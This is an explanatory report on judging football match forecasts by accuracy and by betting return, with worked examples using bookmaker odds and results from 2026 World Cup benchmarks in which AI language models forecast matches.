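# Judging football match forecasts by accuracy and by betting return

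## How is a football match forecast turned into a score?

A football match forecast is a prediction, made before kickoff, of how the match will end. Bookmakers make one every time they offer odds. Statisticians use models to forecast matches from past results, and during the 2026 World Cup several research groups asked AI language models to forecast all 104 matches. To compare these forecasters, we have to turn each forecast into a number after the match. Two such numbers are accuracy, which counts correct forecasts, and betting return, which measures what bets on the forecasts would have earned at the bookmaker's odds.

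### The three results

A match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. The result is the one after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, which the referee adds for interruptions. Extra time and penalty shootouts do not count. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four AI models against the betting market and used this rule because ordinary bets on a match follow it.

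The rule that a match result is the score after 90 minutes hardly matters in a league season, because league matches have no extra time. It can matter in a knockout tournament. Spain won the 2026 World Cup final 1-0 against Argentina, but Ferran Torres scored the goal in the 106th minute, as PBS News reported in *PHOTOS* (2026). The score after 90 minutes was 0-0, so a forecaster who had picked Spain to win the match was right about the champion but wrong about the match result, which was a draw. To separate the two questions, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, asked their AI models for a separate pair of probabilities on which team would advance.

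Most teams at a World Cup play on neutral ground. Ding and colleagues use "home win" to mean a win for the first-listed team.

Home wins, draws and away wins are not equally common. Over nineteen seasons of Serie A, the top Italian league, home teams won 44.1% of matches, away teams won 29.8%, and 26.2% were draws, according to *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026). Home advantage has been shrinking. Home teams won 47.5% of matches in the early seasons of that sample (2007–13) and 40.2% in the latest (2023–26).

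### From probabilities to a pick

A forecast can take two forms, and the simpler is a single pick of home, draw or away. In *WorldCup Arena* (August 2026), Wang, Bian and colleagues had six AI models make this pick before each match, with no way to express doubt.

The other form is three probabilities, one for each result, that add up to 1. Before Norway beat Brazil 2-1 in the last 16, one of the models that Ding and colleagues tested put the chances at 55% for a Brazil win, 25% for a draw and 20% for a Norway win.

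Accuracy is the share of matches in which the forecaster's single pick was the actual result. A forecaster with 70 correct picks out of 104 has an accuracy of 67.3%. If a forecaster gives probabilities, the scorer usually takes the result with the largest probability as the pick. In the Brazil match the pick was a Brazil win, which was wrong, so the forecast scored zero. The 25% and 20% given to the other two results are not used once the pick is made.

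Sometimes two results share the highest probability. Schröder and colleagues then split the credit, so a forecast of 40% home, 40% draw and 20% away scores half a point if the match ends in a home win or a draw, and nothing if the away team wins.

A forecaster's pick is the result with the highest probability, which can still be below 50%. If a home win has a probability of 36% and the other two results have 33% and 31%, the pick is a home win, although the forecaster thinks a home win will probably not happen. A set of probabilities always gives a pick, unless there is a tie for the highest, but nobody can work out the probabilities from the pick alone. Scores that assess the full set of probabilities therefore can't be calculated from a pick.

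### What the odds express

Calculating a betting return requires the odds. Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet pays back per unit staked, including the stake itself. Unlikely results have high odds. In an example from Wheatcroft (2020), *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics*, a winning £10 bet at odds of 2 pays back £20, of which £10 is profit. If the bet loses, the bettor loses the stake.

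Odds are fair if a bettor who took them again and again would break even. For a result with a 25% chance, fair odds are 4, because one bet in four wins and pays back four times the stake, which covers all four bets. With fair odds, the probability is therefore 1 divided by the odds, which is called the inverse odds.

Bookmakers offer slightly less than fair odds to make a profit. Lower odds have higher inverses, so the inverse odds of all the possible results in a match add up to more than 1. The excess is the bookmaker's margin, also called the overround or the vig.

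This excess is a charge to the bettor. A bettor who wants to receive exactly 1 whatever happens has to stake the inverse of each of the three results' odds on that result. If these stakes add up to 1.05, the bettor pays 1.05 to get back 1 and is certain to lose 0.05. The average margin was about 5% for the 104 World Cup matches that Ding and colleagues collected.

To get probabilities out of odds, one has to take the margin back out. The simplest method divides each inverse odds by the sum of all three. With o standing for the decimal odds, the formula, which appears in this form in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019), is:

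implied probability of a home win = (1/o_home) ÷ (1/o_home + 1/o_draw + 1/o_away)

The draw and the away win work the same way, and the three probabilities then add up to 1. The market favourite is the result with the highest implied probability, which is always the one with the lowest odds.

*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) describes the most common way to turn bookmakers' odds into probabilities, which is to divide the inverse of each result's odds by the sum of the inverses. This spreads the bookmaker's margin evenly, as if a bet on any result lost the same on average, but bookmakers' odds do not always behave like that, so other methods exist. Shin's method models the bookmaker as guarding against bettors with inside information, and a power method raises all the inverse odds to the same exponent.

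In the literature, "implied probability" sometimes still includes the bookmaker's margin. Wheatcroft uses "odds implied" probability for the raw inverse odds, and so in places do Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*. The raw figures for a match add up to more than 1, so the margin has to be removed before they are compared with a forecaster's probabilities.

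### One match from start to finish

If a bookmaker offers odds of 1.72 on the home team, 3.60 on the draw and 5.20 on the away team, the inverse odds are 1/1.72 = 0.581, 1/3.60 = 0.278 and 1/5.20 = 0.192. These add up to 1.051, so the bookmaker's margin is about 5.1%, which is typical. Dividing each inverse by 1.051 gives the implied probabilities.

| Result | Decimal odds | Inverse odds | Implied probability | Profit if a stake of 1 on it wins |
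|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.72 | 0.581 | 55.3% | 0.72 |
| Draw | 3.60 | 0.278 | 26.4% | 2.60 |
| Away win | 5.20 | 0.192 | 18.3% | 4.20 |
| Sum | | 1.051 | 100% | |

Shin's method would give the home win, the market favourite, a probability of 56.1% instead of 55.3%, so the choice of method makes little difference in a match like this.

A winning bet makes a profit of stake × (odds − 1), and a losing bet loses the stake. A bet of 1 on the home team at odds of 1.72 therefore makes 0.72 if the home team wins and loses 1 otherwise. A bet of 1 on the draw at odds of 3.60 makes 2.60 if it wins, and a bet of 1 on the away team at odds of 5.20 makes 4.20. Each of these also loses 1 if it fails.

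The same match is simpler to score for accuracy because the odds are not used. A forecaster who picked the home team gets one correct call if that team wins and none if it draws or loses.

The simplest rule for staking over many matches is the flat stake (Wheatcroft says "level stakes"), where the bettor stakes the same amount on every match. The return is then the net profit divided by the total amount staked. Wheatcroft instead uses "return" for the whole payout, including the stake, so a "return" of £20 on a £10 bet in that paper is a 100% return in the sense used here.

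Suppose a bettor puts 1 on each of ten favourites at odds of 1.72. If six of them win, the profit is 6 × 0.72 − 4 = 0.32, a return of 3.2%. If five win, the bettor loses 1.40, a return of −14%. The bettor breaks even if 58.1% of the favourites win (1/1.72), but the implied probability is only 55.3%. If the implied probability is right, backing such favourites loses about 4.9% of the stakes in the long run because of the bookmaker's margin.

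Ding and colleagues calculated what betting $100 on the market favourite in every match of the 2026 World Cup would have earned. The favourites won 71 of 104 matches, an accuracy of 68.3%, and the bets would have made a net profit of $1,041 on total stakes of $10,400, a return of 10.0%. Such a profit from betting on every favourite is unusual, and Ding and colleagues note that favourites won more often at this tournament than their prices implied.

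### Why the odds serve as the yardstick

Forecasters often compare their forecasts with the bookmaker's implied probabilities, or their accuracy with that of always picking the market favourite. Odds are a practical benchmark because they are public and available for nearly every professional match. The bookmaker also commits to them before kickoff, with money at stake, so they don't benefit from hindsight.

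The odds are also hard to beat. *Odd-setters as forecasters* (Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, 2005) compared published odds with a statistical model that used many measurable facts about nearly 10,000 English matches. The model did not outperform the odds, and the odds became better forecasts over the five years of the sample. Competition among bookmakers was intensifying in that period, which probably made careless odds more expensive for them.

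Pitcan's much more recent comparison uses a statistical model that estimates each club's attacking and defensive strength from past goals. On 2,660 Serie A matches from 2019 to 2026, the model picked the right result 53.4% of the time, against 54.8% for the odds. The difference is fewer than 40 matches over seven seasons, so accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the odds are better. But the odds also did better in every season on a score based on all three probabilities, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

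AI models have so far forecast matches about as well as the betting odds, but not clearly better. The six models in WorldCup Arena (August 2026) averaged 63.9% accuracy, while picking the bookmaker's favourite in every match scored 64.4%. None of the four models that Ding and colleagues tested beat the market on the Brier score, which measures error in the full set of probabilities (lower is better). Schröder and colleagues found one model slightly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.497 against 0.498 for the odds, but a difference of 0.001 over 104 matches is too small to be a real lead. All of these models could search the web, where the odds are easy to find. They may have read the odds before making their forecasts, which makes matching the market less impressive.

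The accuracy of a benchmark that always picks the favourite can vary with how the benchmark is built. For the same 104 matches at the 2026 World Cup, Wang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 64.4% and Ding and colleagues reported 68.3%. Some of the difference may come from how they identified the favourite. Wang and colleagues used a handicap line, a bet that gives one team a head start, and Ding and colleagues used the odds on a win, draw and loss.

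The timing of the odds also matters, because bookmakers adjust them until kickoff. Ding and colleagues used opening odds, at least for the knockout matches, while Schröder and colleagues used closing odds, the last before kickoff. According to the newsletter post *A view from the Pinnacle*, closing odds are generally more accurate because they reflect injuries and other late news.

That post is mostly about whether the odds from Pinnacle, a bookmaker with a reputation for the most accurate football odds, are still a sound yardstick. It simulates $1 bets at other bookmakers whenever they offered better odds than Pinnacle's closing odds with the margin removed. If Pinnacle's probabilities were right, the 6,806 such bets since the 2023/24 season should have returned 4.2%, but they returned 1.9%. According to the post, the shortfall may be bad luck, which can still have a large effect over several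 thousand bets, but it's also possible that Pinnacle's odds are becoming less accurate.

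## What does accuracy reward, and what does it miss?

### Why the favourite is the best pick

A correct pick earns one point and a wrong pick earns nothing, so a pick's average score equals the chance that it comes true. In the match worked through above, the implied probabilities were 55.3% for a home win, 26.4% for a draw and 18.3% for an away win. A forecaster who believes these probabilities and wants high accuracy should pick the home team, which scores 0.553 points on average.

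Picking the home team every time in matches with these probabilities gives an accuracy of 55.3%, even though the home team fails to win about 45% of them. A forecaster who instead picks each result as often as it happens does worse. The forecaster doesn't know which matches will be draws, so the home picks are right 55.3% of the time, the draw picks 26.4% and the away picks 18.3%. The overall accuracy is then 0.553² + 0.264² + 0.183², or 40.9%.

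Likewise, the best accuracy anyone can expect over a whole season or tournament is the average, across all the matches, of the probability of the most likely result. If the bookmaker's implied probabilities are right, a person who has never watched football can reach that level by picking the result with the lowest odds in each match, because the odds already include the bookmaker's knowledge of football.

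An accuracy figure therefore means little until it is compared with the favourite baseline, the accuracy of backing the market favourite in every match. A forecaster can beat that baseline only by sometimes picking against the favourite, and doing so raises accuracy on average only when another result is actually more likely. Knowing that the bookmaker has overrated a team isn't enough. If the odds give a team a 60% chance and a forecaster knows that an injury has cut it to 52%, the team is still the most likely winner, so the forecaster's pick stays the same and the extra knowledge doesn't improve accuracy.

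### How closely AI models followed the favourite

The six AI models in WorldCup Arena (August 2026) were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Seed 2.0 Pro. Before each match, they all received the same dossiers on both teams and a bookmaker's handicap line, which showed which team the bookmaker favoured.

The six models averaged 63.9% accuracy, just below the 64.4% from always picking the favourite. Picking at random would score 33.3% on average, and naming the tournament's most common result every time would have scored 45.2%, so the models did far better than uninformed guessing. Claude was the only model to beat the favourite baseline, with 69 correct picks to 67. A majority vote of the six got 68.

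The scores are similar partly because the models picked the bookmaker's favourite in 85.6% to 90.4% of the 104 matches, depending on the model. Any difference in score between a model and the baseline therefore comes from the 10 to 15 matches where their picks differed. The models also agreed with one another on the result in 76% of matches, so comparisons between two models have the same problem.

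*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, July 2026) is a separate benchmark with nearly the same name. Nine of its 13 systems received a prepared package of evidence, including betting odds when available, and the other four searched for their own information. All 13 gave probabilities for the three possible results 24 hours before kickoff.

| Forecaster in WorldCupArena (July 2026) | Accuracy |
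|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 with search (best system) | 70.7% |
| Fan panel, most common pick | 69.7% |
| BetVictor, a bookmaker | 68.3% |
| Polymarket, a prediction market | 65.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research (lowest system) | 58.6% |

The best system was 2.4 points ahead of the bookmaker, or two to three matches over a full World Cup, and one point ahead of the fans. Wang, Gui and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive because the forecasters in the table were not all scored on the same matches and did not all forecast at the same time. The BetVictor odds, for example, were the latest on file before each match, and may reflect news that came out after the systems had made their forecasts.

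Even when forecasters are scored on the same matches, 104 matches are too few to rank them if their accuracies are close. Schröder and colleagues scored seven models on all 104 matches and published an uncertainty range for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 63.7%, with a 95% interval from 54.0% to 72.6%. The seven models' accuracies were only a few points apart, well inside that interval.

Systems with the same accuracy can also differ in their other forecasts. In WorldCupArena (July 2026), GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 with search all had an accuracy of 68.0%, but they predicted the exact score in 13.6%, 11.7% and 10.3% of matches respectively. The systems clearly made different forecasts, though the gap may not mean much because exact scores are largely luck.

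### A 45% pick and a 90% pick

Accuracy counts only whether the pick was right, so forecasts of 45% and 90% for the same result score the same, as Wang, Gui and colleagues point out. Both get one point if the result happens and none if it doesn't.

Researchers noticed long before AI models forecast matches that accuracy ignores how confident a forecast is. *TwitterPaul* (2012), a study of football predictions gathered from Twitter, assumes that a system giving the eventual winner 90% is better than one giving it 51%, so it measures the distance between the forecast probability and the result. That assumption is reasonable for a single match, but over many matches the more confident system is better only if its 90% forecasts come true about nine times in ten, and accuracy can't show whether they do.

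Accuracy ignores how confident a model is in each forecast, and that confidence can be informative. Schröder and colleagues asked each model to rate its overall confidence in every forecast from 0 to 1, then grouped the forecasts by confidence. Accuracy was 49.8% in the least confident group and 73.1% in the most confident. The overall figure of 60-odd percent doesn't show that the models could partly tell which of their forecasts were more likely to be right.

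Accuracy can also change when the forecasts barely do. If a forecaster gives a home win 36% and an away win 35%, moving two points from the first to the second changes the predicted result to an away win. *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018) tested two versions of one statistical model that differed only in how they handled draws. Their scores for the full set of probabilities were almost identical, at 0.2128 and 0.2129, but their accuracies on the same matches were 51.9% and 49.5%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the first version, though the gap probably came from a few matches in which the top probabilities were close.

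### Easy and hard fixtures

The best accuracy a forecaster can expect depends on the matches, because it equals the average probability of each match's most likely result. A favourite may have an 85% chance of beating a much weaker team but only a 40% chance of beating a similar one. When the teams are that similar, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and picks the favourite will be wrong more often than right.

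WorldCupArena (July 2026) split matches by their odds. The systems averaged 55.4% accuracy in balanced matches, where no result had an implied probability above 50%, and 75.5% in matches with a heavy favourite, where one result had an implied probability of at least 65%. That 20-point difference is larger than the 12 points between the best and worst systems in the benchmark, so accuracy can depend more on which matches are scored than on which system makes the forecasts.

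The 55.4% is surprisingly high, since no result in those matches had an implied probability above 50%. This could be because the systems had information that the market lacked or, more simply, because favourites won more often than their odds implied. Ding and colleagues found that teams priced near 48% at this World Cup won 62% of the time, and teams priced near 62% won 78% of the time.

Accuracy by round in WorldCup Arena (August 2026) varied even more.

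| Round | Matches | Draws | Models' accuracy | Correct picks by the six models | Favourite baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group stage | 72 | 20 | 64.4% | 278 of 432 | 63.9% |
| Round of 32 | 16 | 3 | 86.5% | 83 of 96 | 81.2% |
| Round of 16 | 8 | 1 | 52.1% | 25 of 48 | 75.0% |
| Quarter-finals | 4 | 2 | 45.8% | 11 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Semi-finals | 2 | 0 | 8.3% | 1 of 12 | 0.0% |
| Final and third place | 2 | 1 | 8.3% | 1 of 12 | 0.0% |

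Accuracy fell from 86.5% in the round of 32 to 8.3% in the semi-finals, but there were only two semi-finals. Six models made two picks each, and one of the twelve was correct. Because the models usually agreed, the picks weren't independent, and in practice the 8.3% reflects two matches in which the bookmaker's favourite lost. If each favourite had a 45% chance of winning, both would fail to win about 30% of the time.

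Wang and colleagues conclude from this table that accuracy depends on how lopsided a match is and not on how much is known about the teams, since the models did worst in the late rounds, where the dossiers were longest. Lopsidedness should matter, given the arithmetic, and the split by odds in the July benchmark supports this. The late rounds are weak evidence that knowledge of the teams doesn't matter, because there were only 16 matches from the round of 16 onward, and the favourite won just 8 of them. The models did clearly worse than the baseline only in the round of 16, with 52.1% against 75.0% over eight matches.

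For the same reason, accuracy figures from different competitions are not comparable. A World Cup has more matches between strong and weak teams, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. Backing the favourite was right in 64% to 68% of World Cup matches but only 54.8% of the Serie A matches described earlier. The models in *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* scored between 49.5% and 54.9% on its test matches, except the simplest, which scored 45.2%. These models may still have been as good as the AI models of 2026, or better.

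### The draw problem

About a quarter of matches end in a draw, but a draw is almost never the most likely result. If two equal teams each have a 36% chance of winning, a draw has a 28% chance, so a forecaster who wants high accuracy has to pick one of the teams.

The dataset *wc2026 agents* lists the odds, AI forecasts and results for World Cup matches. In the first 18 matches of the tournament, the draw was never the market favourite. It came closest in Côte d'Ivoire against Ecuador, where it had an implied probability of 34.1% and an Ecuador win had 39.1%. Still, the implied probabilities of a draw over the 18 matches add up to 4.1, or about four draws. Eight of the matches were drawn, and the favourite won only eight, when the odds implied about eleven.

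A forecaster who gave the draws a higher probability than the market did would usually get no credit for it. In one of those matches, Spain drew 0-0 with Cape Verde. The market gave the draw 6.9% and Claude gave it 13%, but both had Spain as the clear favourite, at 89% and 82%, so both picked Spain and scored zero.

The six models in WorldCup Arena (August 2026) predicted between 8 and 14 draws each, and 27 occurred. Wang and colleagues describe the models as too conservative about draws, but the low count is not necessarily a mistake. The models had to pick one result for each match, and a forecaster with perfect probabilities might have picked no draws, because in every match a win for one of the teams was more likely than a draw. Picking 27 draws without knowing which matches would be drawn would have lowered their accuracy.

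A forecaster who never picked a draw could have reached at most 74.0% accuracy at this World Cup, by correctly naming the winner of all 77 matches that had one.

Statistical models also have difficulty predicting draws. In *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (2020), three of the four models predicted none of the 75 draws in the test matches, and the fourth identified 26.5%. *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* (2025) compared its own model with several others. Its model had the highest average accuracy, at 52.2%, but was weaker on draws than some of the others, the best of which identified 37% of them.

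Some studies leave out draws, which makes their accuracy look much higher. *Predicting soccer matches with complex networks and machine learning* (2024) reports results with and without draws for three common model types.

| Type of model | Accuracy without drawn matches | Accuracy with drawn matches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 71.4% | 55.0% |
| Logistic regression | 69.4% | 49.3% |
| XGBoost | 66.2% | 55.7% |

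Including draws lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. It also changed the ranking, with XGBoost the least accurate of the three models without draws and the most accurate with them. We can't infer much about how a model would do in a real season from its 71% accuracy on matches that had a winner, because nobody knows beforehand which matches will be drawn.

The draw problem disappears if the question is which team will go through. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) asked AI models to forecast the winners of the 12 World Cup groups and of the 32 knockout matches, including extra time and penalties. The favourite on Polymarket won in 35 of these 44 cases (79.5%). This is much higher than the 64% to 68% for match results, mainly because one of the two teams has to win a knockout match.

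### The Lenovo and Migu contest

The largest public test of accuracy at the 2026 World Cup took place in China. Lenovo, a technology company and official FIFA partner, and Migu, a broadcaster with rights to the tournament, ran the "Human vs. AI World Cup Challenge" (PR Newswire, *Migu and Lenovo Turn World Cup Predictions into a Human vs. AI Competition*, 2026). Twelve Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, predicted every match, and tens of millions of people predicted the same matches.

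Liu Jia (2026) reported in *12个国产AI猜了100场球* ("12 Chinese AIs predicted 100 matches") that after 100 of the 104 matches, the models had got 788 of 1,200 picks right (65.7%), while the users averaged 58.9%. By the end of the tournament, according to People's Daily (2026), the models had fallen to 64.5% (805 of 1,248) and the users to about 56.8%. The two best models, Qwen and China Mobile's Jiutian, each got 72 of 104 right (69.2%).

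All twelve models were wrong about 15 of the first 100 matches. Eleven of these were draws, and the other four were won by teams that most forecasters had not expected to win. People's Daily also reports that the models were right in 81.0% of their picks for the 76 matches with a winner and 17.0% of their picks for the 24 draws. They were good at picking the winner when there was one, but they rarely picked a draw.

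(The count of 24 draws may follow a different rule from the usual one. WorldCup Arena has 26 draws after 90 minutes in the same 100 matches, so the contest may have counted goals in extra time.)

WorldCupArena (July 2026) found similar shared failures, listing three matches that all 13 of its systems got wrong. Two were draws, Spain against Cape Verde and the Netherlands against Japan. The third was the third-place match, which England won 6-4 after every system had picked France.

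The models trailed the users at first, with an accuracy of 43.8% against 54.4% on 13 June, but went ahead on 18 June. Liu attributes the change to the information about the teams that built up during the tournament, which the models could combine better than people. That may be part of it, but the draws probably matter more. Eight of the first 18 matches in *wc2026 agents* were draws, compared with only 12 of the other 54 group matches, based on WorldCup Arena's total of 20 for the group stage. Forecasters who mostly back favourites will do badly in a run of draws and recover when it ends, without learning anything. The news site ifeng (2026), in *12大AI集体预测世界杯*, reported that the twelve models made 108 picks on nine early draws and got only about three right.

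The lead over the users is also hard to interpret. The 58.9% is the average accuracy of individual people, many of whom presumably backed their favourite team or hoped for a surprise. The fan panel in the July benchmark scored 69.7%, but that score is based on the group's most common pick for each match, which cancels out many individual whims. AI beat the humans in the first comparison, but in the second the fans did better than all but one of the 13 systems.

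The reports on the contest compare the models with the users but not with the baseline of always picking the favourite. The twelve models averaged 64.5%, about what a person would have scored by picking the bookmaker's favourite in every match. The exact comparison depends on how the contest treated extra time, but there is no sign that the average model forecast results better than the bookmaker's odds.

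### When accuracy is the right measure

One advantage of accuracy is that everyone understands a result like "the models got 788 of 1,200 right", which matters for a contest with millions of participants. The picks are also easy to collect, because most people can say who they think will win, while far fewer can give three probabilities that add up to 100%.

Accuracy can also be calculated without odds, from just the picks and the results, so it works for a school tournament, old matches whose odds nobody kept, or a league that bookmakers don't cover. Without odds, the baseline can't be the bookmakers' favourite, but it can be something simpler, such as always picking the home team or the team higher in the table.

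Accuracy is the right measure if only the pick matters. In an office competition that gives one point for every correct result, a forecaster's points equal accuracy multiplied by the number of matches. Confidence doesn't affect the points, and picking the most likely result every time gives the highest expected total. This may not be the best way to finish first in a large competition, since many other people will make the same picks. Accuracy is also the right measure for someone who has to name a winner and for whom every wrong answer is equally bad.

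A forecaster judged by accuracy has no reason to give a dishonest pick, since the best result to name is the one they think is most likely. Every match counts the same, so one correct call on an outsider can't make up for many wrong picks.

When accuracy is the only measure available, it helps to compare two forecasters on the matches where their picks differ. In WorldCup Arena (August 2026), Claude beat the favourite baseline by 69 to 67, but their picks differed in at most 15 matches, so the lead of two could easily be chance. If a forecaster were still ahead after several hundred such matches, that would be much better evidence of skill, even without betting prices.

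## Why are some correct calls worth more than others?

Accuracy counts every correct call equally, but the profit from a correct call depends on the bookmaker's odds. For the 2026 World Cup, *wc2026 agents* lists odds of 1.40 for Mexico's win over South Africa and 5.00 for Australia's win over Türkiye. A bet of 1 on each winner made a profit of 0.40 on Mexico and 4.00 on Australia. The Australia bet paid more because bets at odds of 5.00 usually lose.

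### The break-even hit rate

Suppose a bettor always stakes 1 at the same odds o and wins a share h of the bets. Each win makes a profit of o − 1 and each loss costs 1, so the average profit per bet is h × (o − 1) − (1 − h), which simplifies to h × o − 1. This is zero when h = 1/o, the break-even hit rate.

| Odds | Profit on a correct call | Break-even hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0.40 | 71.4% |
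| 2.80 | 1.80 | 35.7% |
| 5.00 | 4.00 | 20.0% |

A forecaster who is right 70% of the time at odds of 1.40 loses 2% of the money staked, while one who is right 25% of the time at odds of 5.00 makes a 25% profit. We therefore need to know the odds as well as the accuracy to work out whether a forecaster would have made money.

If the odds vary between bets, the break-even hit rate is 1 divided by the average odds of the winning bets. In *Can deep football knowledge guarantee betting success?*, Kashnitsky checked 259 predictions by three Russian pundits who bet on almost every match in Spain's La Liga in the 2025-26 season. Two of them won 44% of their bets and came out almost exactly even, so their winning bets must have had average odds of about 2.27.

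### Why every pick is worth the same at fair odds

At fair odds, a correct call on a result with probability q pays back 1/q per unit staked. The call is correct with probability q, so the expected payback is q × 1/q = 1, whatever q is. The table shows this for the match from the start of the report, assuming the implied probabilities are the true ones.

| Pick | Chance of being right | Expected accuracy points | Fair odds | Expected payback on a stake of 1 |
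|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 55.3% | 0.553 | 1.81 | 1 |
| Draw | 26.4% | 0.264 | 3.79 | 1 |
| Away win | 18.3% | 0.183 | 5.47 | 1 |

Accuracy gives the home pick about three times the expected credit of the away pick, because the home pick comes true about three times as often. At fair odds the two picks have the same expected return, because the away pick pays about three times as much when it comes true. A forecaster who only repeats the market's view therefore can't raise the expected return by choosing different picks.

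If the bookmaker's margin is spread evenly, it lowers the expected payback in this match to 0.951 for each of the three results. In *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, Hegarty and Whelan (2023) define an efficient betting market as one where all bets have the same expected payback, and they tested for this in 84,230 matches from 22 European leagues. They sorted the possible bets by implied probability and split them into ten equal groups. A $1 bet paid back $0.98 on average in the group with the most likely results and $0.83 in the group with the least likely.

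Buhagiar, Cortis and Newall (2018), in *Why do some soccer bettors lose more money than others?*, found a similar pattern in 41,003 matches. Bets on home wins with an implied probability of at least 65% lost 1.1% of the money staked, while bets on away wins below 15% lost 29.2%. Correct calls on outsiders pay the most, but not enough to cover the losses on incorrect ones. Picking outsiders at random therefore gives both lower accuracy and a lower return than picking favourites.

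### Three meanings of "hard"

A match can be called hard to predict because it was balanced, because its result was unlikely, or because the odds underrated that result. It seems natural to give more credit for correct calls on hard matches, but only a result that the odds underrate offers an expected profit.

In a balanced match, no result is likely. When Korea Republic played Czechia at the World Cup, the odds were 2.55 on Korea, 3.15 on the draw and 2.85 on Czechia, so the implied probabilities were all between 29.9% and 37.0%. Korea won 2-1, and a correct call made a profit of 1.55 on a stake of 1. But anyone who picks one of these results will be wrong about two times in three, and the odds are set with that in mind. If the implied probabilities were right, the expected payback on a stake of 1 was 0.94 for any of the three.

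Balanced matches matter for accuracy because forecasters disagree on them. The four AI models that Ding and colleagues tested made the same pick in 96 of the 104 matches, and the other eight were close to even in the betting. In each of those eight, one model disagreed with the other three. A model that picked correctly in these matches may not have been better at forecasting football than the others.

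An unlikely result in a lopsided match is hard to call for a different reason, because another result was much more likely. The draw between Spain and Cape Verde had odds of 14.29, so a correct call would have made a profit of 13.29 per unit staked. The break-even hit rate at those odds is 7.0%, just above the 6.9% chance that the market gave the draw, so someone who regularly backs such draws should expect to lose a little. Ding and colleagues found eight matches that all four models got wrong, each time by backing the favourite. A forecaster who had called one of the eight correctly would have stood out, but anyone who picks enough outsiders will be right now and then.

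The odds underrate a result, whether a favourite's win, an outsider's win or a draw, when its true probability is higher than the break-even hit rate. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, give the expected profit on a stake of 1 as p × o − 1, where p is the true probability and o the odds. Nobody knows the true probability of a football result, so bettors use a forecast instead. A value bet is one where the forecast probability times the odds is above 1.

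On Prophet Arena, a University of Chicago benchmark in which AI models forecast real events, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning a football match when the market gave it 11%. Toronto won and the bet paid nine times the stake, according to the University of Chicago's *Breaking new ground in machine learning and AI*. The expected payback on a stake of 1 was 2.70 if the model's 30% was right, but 0.99 if the market's 11% was right, in which case the model was lucky. One match isn't enough to tell which estimate was right, because teams with an 11% chance win about one match in nine.

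It takes many bets to show that someone can find underrated results. Kaunitz and colleagues tried to find them using the odds of up to 32 bookmakers on 479,440 matches from 2005 to 2015. They averaged the bookmakers' odds on each result instead of making their own forecasts, turned the average into a probability and subtracted five percentage points, mainly to allow for the bookmakers' margin. They bet whenever a bookmaker's odds were high enough to be profitable at that lower probability. For example, if the average odds were 2.00, the average probability was 50% and the adjusted one 45%, so they bet if any bookmaker offered more than 2.22.

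| Simulated bets | Bets won | Average odds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds above the estimated fair value (56,435 bets) | 44.4% | 2.30 | +3.5% |
| Random picks at the best available odds | 38.9% | 3.10 | −3.3% |

The strategy made a profit even though it won only 44.4% of its bets. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 54.8% accuracy from picking the favourite in Serie A, because the strategy skipped most matches and chose its bets by price.

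The average odds of all bets are a poor guide to the break-even hit rate. The random bets had average odds of 3.10, which would put the break-even rate at 32.3%, but they won 38.9% of the time and still lost money. The few bets at very long odds raised the average and hardly ever won.

### The most likely result and the best bet

A forecaster can think one result is the most likely and another is the better bet. Before Australia played Türkiye, Claude gave its own probabilities for the match, and *wc2026 agents* lists them next to the odds.

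| Result | Odds | Implied probability | Claude's probability | Claude's probability × odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia win | 5.00 | 19.0% | 30% | 1.50 |
| Draw | 3.75 | 25.3% | 27% | 1.01 |
| Türkiye win | 1.70 | 55.8% | 43% | 0.73 |

To maximize its expected accuracy, Claude had to pick Türkiye, because its own forecast made a Türkiye win the most likely result. If Claude's probabilities were right, a bet on Türkiye had an expected loss of 27%, the worst of the three possible results, while a bet on Australia had an expected profit of 50%. Claude bet $25 on Türkiye, and Australia won 2-0.

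Claude gave Mexico a 66% chance of winning and bet on it at odds of 1.40. The call was correct and the bet won, but it was a bad bet by Claude's own forecast, because 0.66 × 1.40 is 0.92, which means an average loss of about 8% of the stake.

Disagreeing with the odds isn't enough to make a profit. For Ghana against Panama, Claude gave Panama a 37% chance of winning and the market gave it 29.5%. At odds of 3.20, Panama was a value bet by Claude's forecast, with an expected profit of 18%. Claude bet on Panama, and Ghana won 1-0. A value bet depends on the forecast behind it, and when a forecast differs from the odds, the error is often in the forecast.

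### Ten matches and two forecasters

Accuracy and return can rank two forecasters in opposite orders even when both forecast the same matches. Suppose forecasters A and B each stake 1 unit on their pick in each of ten matches. In six matches, the favourite has odds of 1.40 and wins. In the other four, each team has odds of 2.80 and there is no draw.

| Forecaster | Favourites right (of 6) | Balanced matches right (of 4) | Accuracy | Total payback | Return |
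|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 70% | 6 × 1.40 + 1 × 2.80 = 11.20 | +12% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 60% | 3 × 1.40 + 3 × 2.80 = 12.60 | +26% |

A is more accurate, but B has the higher return. A called three more favourites correctly, which paid back 4.20 units, while B called two more balanced matches correctly, which paid back 5.60. The difference of 1.40 is 14% of the ten units staked. At these odds, one correct call in a balanced match pays back as much as two correct calls on favourites.

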